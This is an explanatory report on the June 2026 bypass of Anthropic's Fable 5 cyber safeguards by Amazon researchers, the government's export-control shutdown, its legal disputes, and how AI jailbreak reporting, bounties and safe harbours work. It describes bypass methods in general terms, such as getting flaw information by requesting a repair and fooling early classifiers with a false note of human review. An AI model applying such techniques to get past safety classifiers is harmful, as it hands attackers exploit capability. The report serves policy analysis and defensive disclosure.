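On Sunday 14 June, a group of security professionals led by Stamos published an open letter calling for an end to the export controls. According to SC Media, they titled it "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" and addressed it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Over 40 people had signed it by that evening and about 100 by the next day, including Moussouris, the computer scientist Paul Vixie and Sophos chief executive Joe Levy.

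The signatories said that other models, including GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi, could review code for flaws much as Fable 5 had for Amazon. Anthropic's later comparison supports this.

They also said that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and turning them into exploits but "not uniquely good" at it. That is harder to accept, because Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model, and in its Firefox tests Mythos 5 succeeded ten times as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic has an interest in advertising its model's strength, but if its figures are roughly right, a serious bypass of Fable 5 would give attackers something they couldn't get from Opus.

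Stamos distinguished the products more sharply than the letter did. He told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks, and that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel and ask for every security bug. He said Amazon was not claiming otherwise.

The letter shows that many experienced people thought the government had overreacted. It is weaker evidence about the finding itself, because Moussouris says her fellow signatories had not yet read the paper. They relied on her account and on what they knew other models could do. But much of their argument didn't depend on the paper. They thought taking the best tools away from defenders would do harm while attackers could keep using other models, including Chinese ones.

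### A failed block or no real gain?

Whether a stated block failed depends on the output. Anthropic classified fixing already identified vulnerabilities as benign in the list of cyber uses it published in July, so the patches themselves look permissible. The researchers' first request, for a review, probably fell in the low-risk band. Fable 5 refused it, but they got much the same information by asking for a repair.

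The exploit demonstration is harder to excuse. Exploit development is in the high-risk band, and the list makes no exception for exploits that weaker models can write. Anthropic still treats the whole finding as a borderline case within the safety margin, without explaining why the demonstration doesn't count as exploit development. Moussouris's emphasis on manual steps suggests a possible defence, that the model did not generate the exploit automatically. This defence is less convincing because Anthropic itself says the model "produced code" showing how to exploit the flaw.

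The list is also an imperfect standard for judging the June test, because Anthropic wrote it after the dispute and says it describes the classifiers' current intended behaviour, which may not exactly match what the company intended at launch. The best reading is still that the researchers got past the safety margin and that one output probably crossed a line Anthropic meant to enforce.

That would be a real failure, but it seems to have given attackers no new capability on the tasks in the paper. An attacker who wanted this exploit could have asked Haiku 4.5 for it and avoided Fable 5's classifiers.

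The argument that nothing new was gained has a gap, however. If every model can do a task, that task can't reveal whether a bypass gives access to the strongest model's extra ability. A better test would use vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 mostly can't, with the same tools and number of attempts for each model. Let M and O be the shares that Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 find, and F the share that Fable 5 finds when the researchers use the bypass. The fraction of Mythos's extra ability that the bypass recovers is then:

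(F − O) / (M − O)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mythos 5 finds 80% of the flaws and Opus 4.8 finds 10%. If Fable 5 finds 12% with the bypass, it has recovered about 3% of the 70-point difference, and Anthropic would seem right to call the jailbreak minor. If Fable 5 finds 66%, it has recovered 80% of the difference, and the officials' alarm would seem much more reasonable. On the vulnerabilities in Amazon's paper, Opus 4.8 did as well as Fable 5, and Mythos 5 could hardly have done much better, so M − O is close to zero and the formula gives no meaningful answer.

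Some broader evidence supports Anthropic. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, though this doesn't directly answer the question about hard vulnerabilities.

The lack of any demonstrated gain should count for more than the safeguard's failure to block the request when judging how dangerous the finding was. That failure was a good reason to try the same request on harder code, ideally in a test run by someone other than Anthropic. By itself, it was weak evidence that Fable 5 had made Mythos's most dangerous abilities publicly available.

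## How did the finding lead to the model's withdrawal?

Fable 5 was available to the public for less than four days. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told the White House about the bypass on Thursday 11 June, and by about 10 pm on Friday Anthropic had switched the model off. Much of the detail about those two days comes from unnamed sources, and the last column of the table shows where. All times are in US Eastern Time.

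| Date | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| By 11 June | Amazon tells Anthropic about the bypass | Herrera and Nolan, without an exact date |
| 11 June | Jassy raises it with White House officials, then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Herrera and Nolan, from two unnamed sources |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon gives officials its report | Axios, from unnamed sources |
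| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours pressing Anthropic to withdraw the model | Axios, from an unnamed official |
| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Axios, from an unnamed Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's directive | Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access | Axios |
| 26 June | The department lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic |
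| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 | Anthropic |

### How the finding reached the White House

It seems fairly certain that Jassy spoke to officials. According to GeekWire, the technology news outlet The Information broke the story with two sources. Reuters and Fortune also had sources for it. The reports are less clear about how the subject came up.

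Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the bypass on a call with White House officials that had been scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day, but also told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other labs.

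Politico reported a different version, which Nolan (2026) repeats in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. A source familiar with Amazon's discussions said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon's public statement somewhat supports this, since a spokesperson said it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks". But the spokesperson would not discuss details, and Amazon has not confirmed that any conversation took place.

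Both versions could be true. Officials might have asked Amazon for its opinion of Fable 5, and Jassy might then have passed on the result during a call about something else. Both versions come from people close to Amazon, and both make it look less as if the company informed on a business in which it had invested billions.

Later testimony did not settle the matter. In July, Representative Pramila Jayapal questioned Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns before the directive. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

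Kessler did not say when that evaluation took place. A US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, but gave no date either. The directive came less than a day after Amazon handed over its report, so if the government tested the bypass before acting, it did so in less than a day.

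Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. It did not name them or report what they said, so they may have found flaws of their own or only heard about Amazon's. The number seems to come from Axios alone. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* repeats it and credits Axios. A Reuters story in Arab News, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), partly supports Axios's account, because one unnamed source described Jassy as "among tech leaders" who had raised concerns.

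### What officials and Anthropic said to each other

On Friday 12 June, several officials spoke to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which relays Politico's reporting, lists Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Kessler joined for part of the discussions, so he had some first-hand knowledge when he testified.

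The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). NDTV reports that the effort to persuade Anthropic lasted around 24 hours, but that is about the whole time between Jassy's call and the directive, so the figure probably includes the officials' discussions among themselves. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government gave no sign that it saw a national security threat before it demanded that Anthropic fix the bypass or remove the models.

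Accounts of the 90-minute deadline also differ. The Anthropic source who spoke to Axios said it was given at 1 pm, which means it ran out at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the directive arrived. The Decoder describes the 90 minutes as part of the directive, which would put the deadline at about 6:50 pm.

The earlier time is more plausible. Herrera and Nolan also place the deadline before the directive, and Anthropic says the directive took effect immediately, which is inconsistent with a 90-minute grace period. The 1 pm demand was made by telephone and apparently had no legal force, which would explain why Anthropic could let the deadline pass. No named official has confirmed either version.

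The US official in Axios' later account said Lutnick also called Amodei that day, at President Trump's direction. Lutnick told Amodei to resolve the issue fast and warned him that a letter imposing export controls was coming.

In a post on X on 13 June, the Trump adviser David Sacks wrote that when the administration told Anthropic about the jailbreak, Amodei said it was not a serious risk and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). In Nolan's summary of the post, Amodei could either fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused to do either.

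Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said Anthropic initially held that the finding was "not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. But a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Both sources were unnamed.

In its statement that night, Anthropic complained that the directive gave no specific details of the national security concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow potential jailbreak. By then, however, Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the directive, and Amazon had told it about the bypass before Jassy told the White House. Anthropic seems to have known what the researchers had done, but not why the government considered it so dangerous.

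The two accounts are therefore easier to reconcile than they seem. Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow and that other models could do the same things. Officials could easily have taken that as a refusal to fix the bypass, while Anthropic could see it as a disagreement about whether the finding was serious. Anthropic clearly declined to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, since it kept the model online until after the directive came. Nobody has published a record of the calls, so it is unproven whether Amodei also ruled out a fix.

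Anthropic could also hardly have fixed the flaw in the 90 minutes allowed, since it later needed more than two weeks to train a new classifier and get the government to accept it. The demand to "fix it or withdraw it" was therefore in effect a demand for withdrawal.

Four House members from both parties asked about much of this in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked when the government first told Anthropic of its concerns, whether it asked the company to pause or repair the model before issuing the directive, and whether it shared the facts behind its decision. They requested a response by 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) quotes Trump saying that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", but he was talking about its conduct after the directive, so this doesn't contradict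 Sacks.

Accounts also differ on whether the government approved the launch. Anthropic says it had the government's explicit approval to release Fable 5, and a person close to the company told Reuters the same. Earlier, a source close to Anthropic had made the weaker claim to Axios that the government knew the release date and did not object. An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic did know this, but it had said at launch that some jailbreaks were likely, so any government testers who took the announcement seriously would have known it too.

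### Why a rule about foreigners took the model from everyone

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to a single company to tell it that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

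The wording applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" doctrine. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an answer from Fable 5 is such a release, then answering a question from a French engineer visiting California is an export to France. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the definition of a foreign national covers everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States.

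Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses. It would also have needed to know the nationality of every user in the United States, and the directive took effect immediately, which left no time to build a reliable check. Serving only American companies would not have worked either, because they employ foreigners, and so does Anthropic.

The government may have wanted the shutdown. The US official who told Axios about Lutnick's first call said that Amodei called back that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the nationality rule was meant to withdraw the models from everyone, including American users. However, this account comes from one unnamed official, and Sacks said the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly after Amodei's refusal.

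In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to Reuters, which saw the letter (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald). Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, but it was unclear which group, or how the White House knew. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

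### The legal objections

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second is a regulation that allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

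Lawyers' main objection is that using a model over the internet is not an export. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote access to cloud software as outside the rules if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

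The Harvard Law Review essay reaches a similar conclusion from the meaning of "release". BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone using Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

The essay also considers how the government might respond. It could argue that a foreign lab can acquire some of Fable 5's abilities without seeing its weights through distillation, which means collecting a huge number of a model's answers and training another model on them. Anthropic has complained about foreign labs doing this. But the export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from deemed exports, even though experts can sometimes laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation should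 not make access count as a release. The analogy is good but not decisive, since a court might treat distillation differently if it proved much easier than reverse engineering.

The essay also discusses a theory suggested by law professor Alan Rozenshtein, that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop another controlled item. This theory avoids the problem with "release", because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick put the licence requirement on the models rather than on particular answers, and he did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help to develop.

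The military intelligence ground applies to a limited set of countries, but the directive covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown accepts that, given the models' reported offensive capabilities, publicly available facts support a finding of risk, but it considers a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, complained to Reuters that the order stopped even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research and development.

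The House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. Kessler testified that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, because "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments. That may be right for the military intelligence regulation, but it does not obviously apply to the emerging technology section, which was the letter's other ground and the one the House members had asked about.

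Another objection concerns free speech. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that courts have treated published computer code as protected speech, and that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The export rules also exempt widely disseminated software, which the Harvard Law Review essay calls a plausible way out for Anthropic. But the main objection is that using Fable 5 over the internet does not transfer the model to anyone, and if that is right, it is hard to argue that Anthropic had disseminated it to the public.

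Of these objections, the one about remote access is the hardest for the government to answer, because BIS's own advice supports it. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction. In its complaint, the company argues that the government exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. The department dropped the licence requirement a week after the company sued, which may have left the court little to decide.

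### How access came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Tom Brown, a co-founder of the company, spoke to Lutnick and Cairncross several times that weekend, and three technical staff were scheduled to attend a meeting at the Commerce Department on Monday. By Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had reached an impasse. But two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore both models and develop a way to judge future jailbreaks.

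The US official who spoke to Axios said Anthropic had wanted to show it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning further changes. CAISI and the National Security Agency told the company that those changes were not good enough, so it made more. The heads of the various agencies then gave their approval one by one. In its public account, Anthropic says it worked closely with the government on a new classifier, but does not mention a rejected first attempt.

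On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list had over 100 organisations, including federal agencies. The letter, which Axios quotes in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Without that exemption, the approved organisations would have had to check the nationality of their staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

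Fable 5 had far stronger safeguards than Mythos 5 but stayed offline, probably because the government could decide which organisations got Mythos 5, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Four days later Lutnick told Brown that the two models no longer needed export licences, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic switched Fable 5 back on for users worldwide on 1 July, a little over 18 days after taking it down.

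## Where can an outsider report a flaw, and what happens to the report?

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so its researchers presumably knew whom to tell about their bypass. A researcher without such ties would have had a harder time reporting the same finding. Anthropic's main bug bounty runs on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programmes for many companies. The bounty's rules of 7 May 2026 excluded jailbreaks and gave a separate email address for reporting them. A second Anthropic bounty did pay for jailbreaks, but only for universal ones that unlocked information about biological threats. Neither bounty covered a narrow cyber jailbreak, so the researcher would probably have had to email the finding without knowing whether anyone would respond.

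Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the model came back on 1 July.

### Which programmes take jailbreaks

Companies designed most of their bounties for ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that exposes another customer's data. Google's 2024 post *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why the company excluded jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its effect on other users is hard to assess. Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same flaw. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, which would make it impossible to fix them all.

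The point about sessions is weaker for a model with strong hacking skills, because an exploit can harm people who don't use the model. The problem of duplicates is harder to answer, because two people can send different prompts that work for the same reason, and both they and the company may be unable to tell.

Google continued to exclude jailbreaks when it launched a dedicated reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. It still wants people to report them, but through the feedback functions in its products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the top reward goes to attacks that change a victim's account or data. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the maximum at $30,000.

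Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays from $250 to $30,000 for security flaws in the company's AI assistant. Reports of harmful content don't normally earn a payment, though people can submit them through the same portal by selecting "AI derived harm". Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI. But an outside tester often can't tell whether a harmful answer got through because of the model or a filter Microsoft added, so the report may well go to the wrong company first.

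OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, mainly for flaws in AI agents, such as hidden text that makes a user's agent leak that user's data. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI may make an exception for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Few jailbreaks will meet the second condition, because developers usually fix them by retraining a classifier.

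OpenAI does pay for flaws in its biology safeguards. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak. In July OpenAI (2026) made this an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward. OpenAI can pay far more for an exceptional security flaw in its software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports bonuses for a reliable proof of concept and for researchers who keep sending good reports.

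According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), researchers apply to join its biology bounty, sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive a set of harmful questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer. They also get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced public model with its current classifiers. In announcing its new cyber programme, Anthropic did not mention payment, confidentiality terms or a deadline for a reply. It runs a separate bounty for cyber jailbreaks with Gray Swan.

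| Programme | Jailbreaks accepted | Top reward for a jailbreak | Terms on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None announced | None announced |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal, biological | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, even for fixed jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal, biological | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, safety | None, with case-by-case exceptions | Case by case | None announced |
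| Google, AI products | None, but product feedback is open | None | Reasonable notice to Google |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Harmful content, outside the bounty | Normally none | Coordinated disclosure |

Reporting channels serve narrow jailbreaks worst. Someone who finds a prompt that gets a model to answer a single dangerous biology question can email Anthropic. OpenAI would give them at most a discretionary award for a partial success, and only after they had joined its private programme.

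### From arrival to closure

A freelancer who finds a prompt that sometimes gets Fable 5 to write an exploit can submit it to the cyber programme on HackerOne. Anthropic's staff then make nearly all the decisions about the report.

Somebody first has to notice the report. At the end of June, Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its key jailbreak submission channels around the clock. It did not list those channels, so it is unclear whether a report to the older email address would get the same attention. Under its ordinary security bounty, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a submission within three business days. That is reasonable for most software bugs, but in June the government issued its directive about a day after receiving Amazon's report.

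A report can stall because the finder chose the wrong programme. OpenAI's safety and security teams sort submissions together and can move them between their two bounties. Reports sent as product feedback seem more likely to get lost, since a serious jailbreak arrives by the same route as complaints about rude or mistaken answers.

Staff then try to reproduce the jailbreak. Google found that even a well-written report with a clear video was sometimes not enough to do this. Closely related models can respond differently to the same prompt, and a flaw can disappear and come back as the company adjusts a model. After repeated failures, staff can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the prompt works about once in a hundred attempts.

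The arithmetic shows how much work that last possibility can create. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a jailbreak with success rate p needs this many attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If an attack works 1% of the time, staff would need about 300 attempts to be fairly sure of reproducing it, compared with five if it works half the time. OpenAI requires a success rate of at least 50% for reports of hidden text that hijacks another person's agent, which saves its staff many retries. The same rule for jailbreaks would exclude some that still matter, because an attacker with a script can easily make 300 attempts.

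A researcher who finds a flaw can help by sending full records of the test, including failed attempts. Microsoft asks for the conversation ID, which presumably lets its staff look up their own record of the exchange. But measuring how often an attack works means sending a forbidden request repeatedly, which can get an account banned, so a careful report may be riskier to prepare than a careless one.

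Once the staff have reproduced the jailbreak, they decide how serious it is. Anthropic intends to use Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), the five-level scale it proposed in July. Staff may raise the initial CJS level but not lower it, which makes it harder to play down an awkward finding. However, they still choose the scores used to calculate that level, and the draft gives a finder who disagrees no way to appeal.

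The rating affects how fast Anthropic acts. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It has set no deadline for the others. That is partly sensible, because a minor jailbreak may not justify the extra false positives that a fix would cause. But the person who reported the jailbreak may not be able to tell whether Anthropic decided against a fix or neglected the report.

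Companies may also wait for a broader repair instead of fixing each reported flaw separately. In an example from ordinary software, Anthropic was reworking the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming tool, in May and warned participants in its security bounty that it would probably close new reports of ways around them as duplicates. Microsoft often does not pay for reports of a type of flaw that it is already working to mitigate as a whole. A single broad repair can be better than many small ones, but a researcher may see a report closed while the flaw is still there.

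After the repair, someone should retry the original jailbreak and variations on it. Anthropic has promised to share the new safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks with government partners for independent testing. It has not promised to share them with the person who reported the flaw. Members of its biology bounty can still retest with their free copy of the model, but the freelancer in this example would have to use an ordinary account and risk being flagged again.

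Anthropic's ordinary security bounty contains its clearest commitments to people who report flaws. Anthropic promises to tell them whether it has confirmed the flaw, to make its best efforts to keep them updated, and to credit them publicly if they agree. Those terms exclude jailbreaks, so the freelancer may be treated similarly, but no rule guarantees it.

### When the finder can publish

Coordinated disclosure depends on a fix or a deadline, and the developers' terms differ most on this point. Google asks for reasonable notice and rewards only researchers who allow time for a repair. It sums up its policy as "we buy bugs, not silence", and sometimes comments on drafts researchers share before publication.

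In its security rules, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but it also tells them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw to the public or any third party until it gives written permission. The rules set no deadline for Anthropic to answer, so a researcher could wait indefinitely and has no way to force an answer without breaking them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic uses the requirement to suppress reports.

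The biology bounty is stricter still. Participants may say that they took part, but they need Anthropic's express permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one that the company has already fixed. Some secrecy makes sense, because a description of an old biology jailbreak could help someone build a new one, and the old one may still work occasionally. But if the secrecy is permanent, other researchers can't check whether the repair worked or learn from the method.

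The confidentiality terms of Anthropic's biology bounty could also keep a warning from reaching other developers. Anthropic's security bounty expressly allows researchers to report similar flaws to other organisations, but the biology bounty's terms contain no such exception. If a participant's jailbreak also worked on an OpenAI model, the wording suggests that the participant would need Anthropic's consent before telling OpenAI.

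### Institutes, rivals and software bodies

Government testers can report flaws more directly. Under their agreements with Anthropic, CAISI and UK AISI reported flaws both before and after the company deployed its safeguards. In one case, government testers got past early classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the flaw. The testers were already working with the people who could fix the flaws, so Anthropic did not have to pick their reports out from everyone else's.

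These agreements are between an institute and a developer, and they give a freelancer no rights. A freelancer's finding may still reach the government through Anthropic, which has promised to notify the appropriate officials when someone identifies a significant jailbreak. Anthropic decides what is significant, so officials may not hear of a jailbreak it rates as minor, even if they would have disagreed, unless the finder tells them.

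Developers can also tell each other about flaws. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and in March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. One report could lead to several repairs, since a jailbreak of one company's model sometimes works on others. But the exchange is private, and the person who found the flaw takes no part in it and has no obvious way to check whether another developer received the warning.

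Outsiders can also report flaws through third-party bounty programs. One of these, 0DIN, collects jailbreaks from researchers around the world and tests new models against them. Eleven of the jailbreaks in its catalogue reportedly worked on Fable 5. The results help a developer only if the details reach someone who can act on them.

If a vendor doesn't act on a report of a flaw in ordinary software, the researcher can turn to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC contacts the vendor, helps when a flaw affects several companies, and by default publishes the flaw 45 days after the first report, even if there is no patch. It has also handled some jailbreaks. In April 2025 it published a note on two techniques that worked on models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

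CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure deadline works less well for jailbreaks. When CERT/CC publishes an unpatched software flaw, users can switch off the affected feature or stop using the program. People can't protect themselves this way from a stranger who has jailbroken a model, so publishing the details mainly helps attackers and embarrasses the developer, though embarrassment can be useful if it gets the flaw fixed. CERT/CC can instead describe the technique in general terms, but then others may not be able to confirm that it works.

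The CVE list, which gives each publicly known software vulnerability its own number, fits even less well. It mainly lets people refer to the same flaw and check which versions of a product have it. But a developer can change the classifiers around a hosted model without changing the model's name, and customers have nothing to install. It is also unclear what would count as one entry, since a jailbreak may be a single prompt or a strategy with thousands of variations.

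Some AI flaws belong on the CVE list. In 2025 Microsoft obtained a CVE number for EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant for office software that let an attacker extract a company's data by sending an email. Exposing data to someone who has no right to it is a standard kind of security harm. By contrast, a person who persuades Fable 5 to write an exploit has not stolen anything from Anthropic or another user.

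### The legal risk to the finder

The most likely penalty for testing a safeguard without permission is losing an account. OpenAI's terms of use forbid users to bypass its safety mitigations, and Anthropic's usage policy forbids unauthorised jailbreaks. A ban can end the research, and someone who also relies on the account for paid work could lose income.

Lawsuits and prosecutions seem much less likely, but the law is unclear enough to worry a cautious researcher. The main American computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read "exceeding authorised access" narrowly, holding that it means entering parts of a computer that are off limits to the user, not merely using permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

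That reading should help someone who types unusual prompts into an account they are allowed to use, because they get answers from the model but do not enter anyone else's files. A developer could argue that a safety classifier is itself a barrier and that whatever lies behind it is off limits, but this seems weak for an ordinary jailbreak, because the user is still exchanging text with the same service. The argument would be stronger if the tester had taken over another person's account or reached the developer's internal systems.

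The Justice Department said in 2022 that federal prosecutors should not bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. Its policy covers people who test for security flaws to make computers or their users safer. A jailbreak that produces harmful text may or may not count as a security flaw. The policy also does not bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits.

Copyright law is another source of legal uncertainty for researchers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and AI models run on copyrighted software. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption for work on bias and other harmful outputs of AI models, but the Librarian of Congress refused it on the Copyright Office's recommendation. The Office was not persuaded that section 1201 was preventing the research, since many of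 the obstacles researchers described, such as account bans, came from the companies' control of their own platforms.

The Copyright Office's reasoning suggests that many jailbreaks do not violate section 1201, but without an exemption, people who test safeguards have no firm protection if a court disagrees. Even with an exemption, a company could still close their accounts.

### What the safe harbours leave out

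In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from being sued by the company if they followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Developers could let an independent body, such as a university, decide who qualifies as a researcher, or set up an independent review for people who lose access.

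The technical part, a promise not to suspend accounts, is harder for a company to accept because it could help an attacker who claims to be a researcher, at least until somebody checks. A company that had no plans to sue anyone gives up little by promising not to. Outside approval of researchers would reduce the danger from false claims, but it would take time and might favour academics over talented amateurs without an institution.

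In its security bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its rules, but it doesn't mention account suspensions. The company keeps the "sole determination" of whether someone acted in good faith. Researchers must also comply with all applicable laws, so the promise is least reliable when they most need it, which is when the legality of their testing is in dispute.

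This promise may not cover jailbreaks. It applies to people who look for vulnerabilities in accordance with the policy, and the policy excludes jailbreaks from the programme but invites people to report them by email. A researcher could argue that the invitation implies permission. Anthropic could settle the question by adding one sentence that extends the safe harbour to those emails.

In January 2026, HackerOne introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can make to outside researchers. A company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorised, agrees not to sue, and waives terms of service that would forbid the testing. The company also promises to support a researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. Unlike a traditional security safe harbour, this one covers tests of how a model behaves as well as flaws in code.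 It applies only to systems that the company owns or controls, so a promise from a firm that builds on another developer's model does not bind that developer.

HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May rules leaves blank the fields for the AI safe harbour and for the platform's older standard promise, which covers security research. The record of Anthropic's previous disclosure programme shows the older promise as adopted, but Anthropic closed that programme and moved its reports into the bounty. The blanks may be an administrative oversight, and the later programme for cyber jailbreaks could have its own terms, but a researcher would be unwise to assume they are protected.

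Google's usage rules give researchers some protection. Its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, and the company said in 2024 that security researchers could rely on these exceptions when they report flaws through product feedback. Microsoft offers a legal safe harbour through its Copilot bounty programme, but the programme mostly excludes harmful content.

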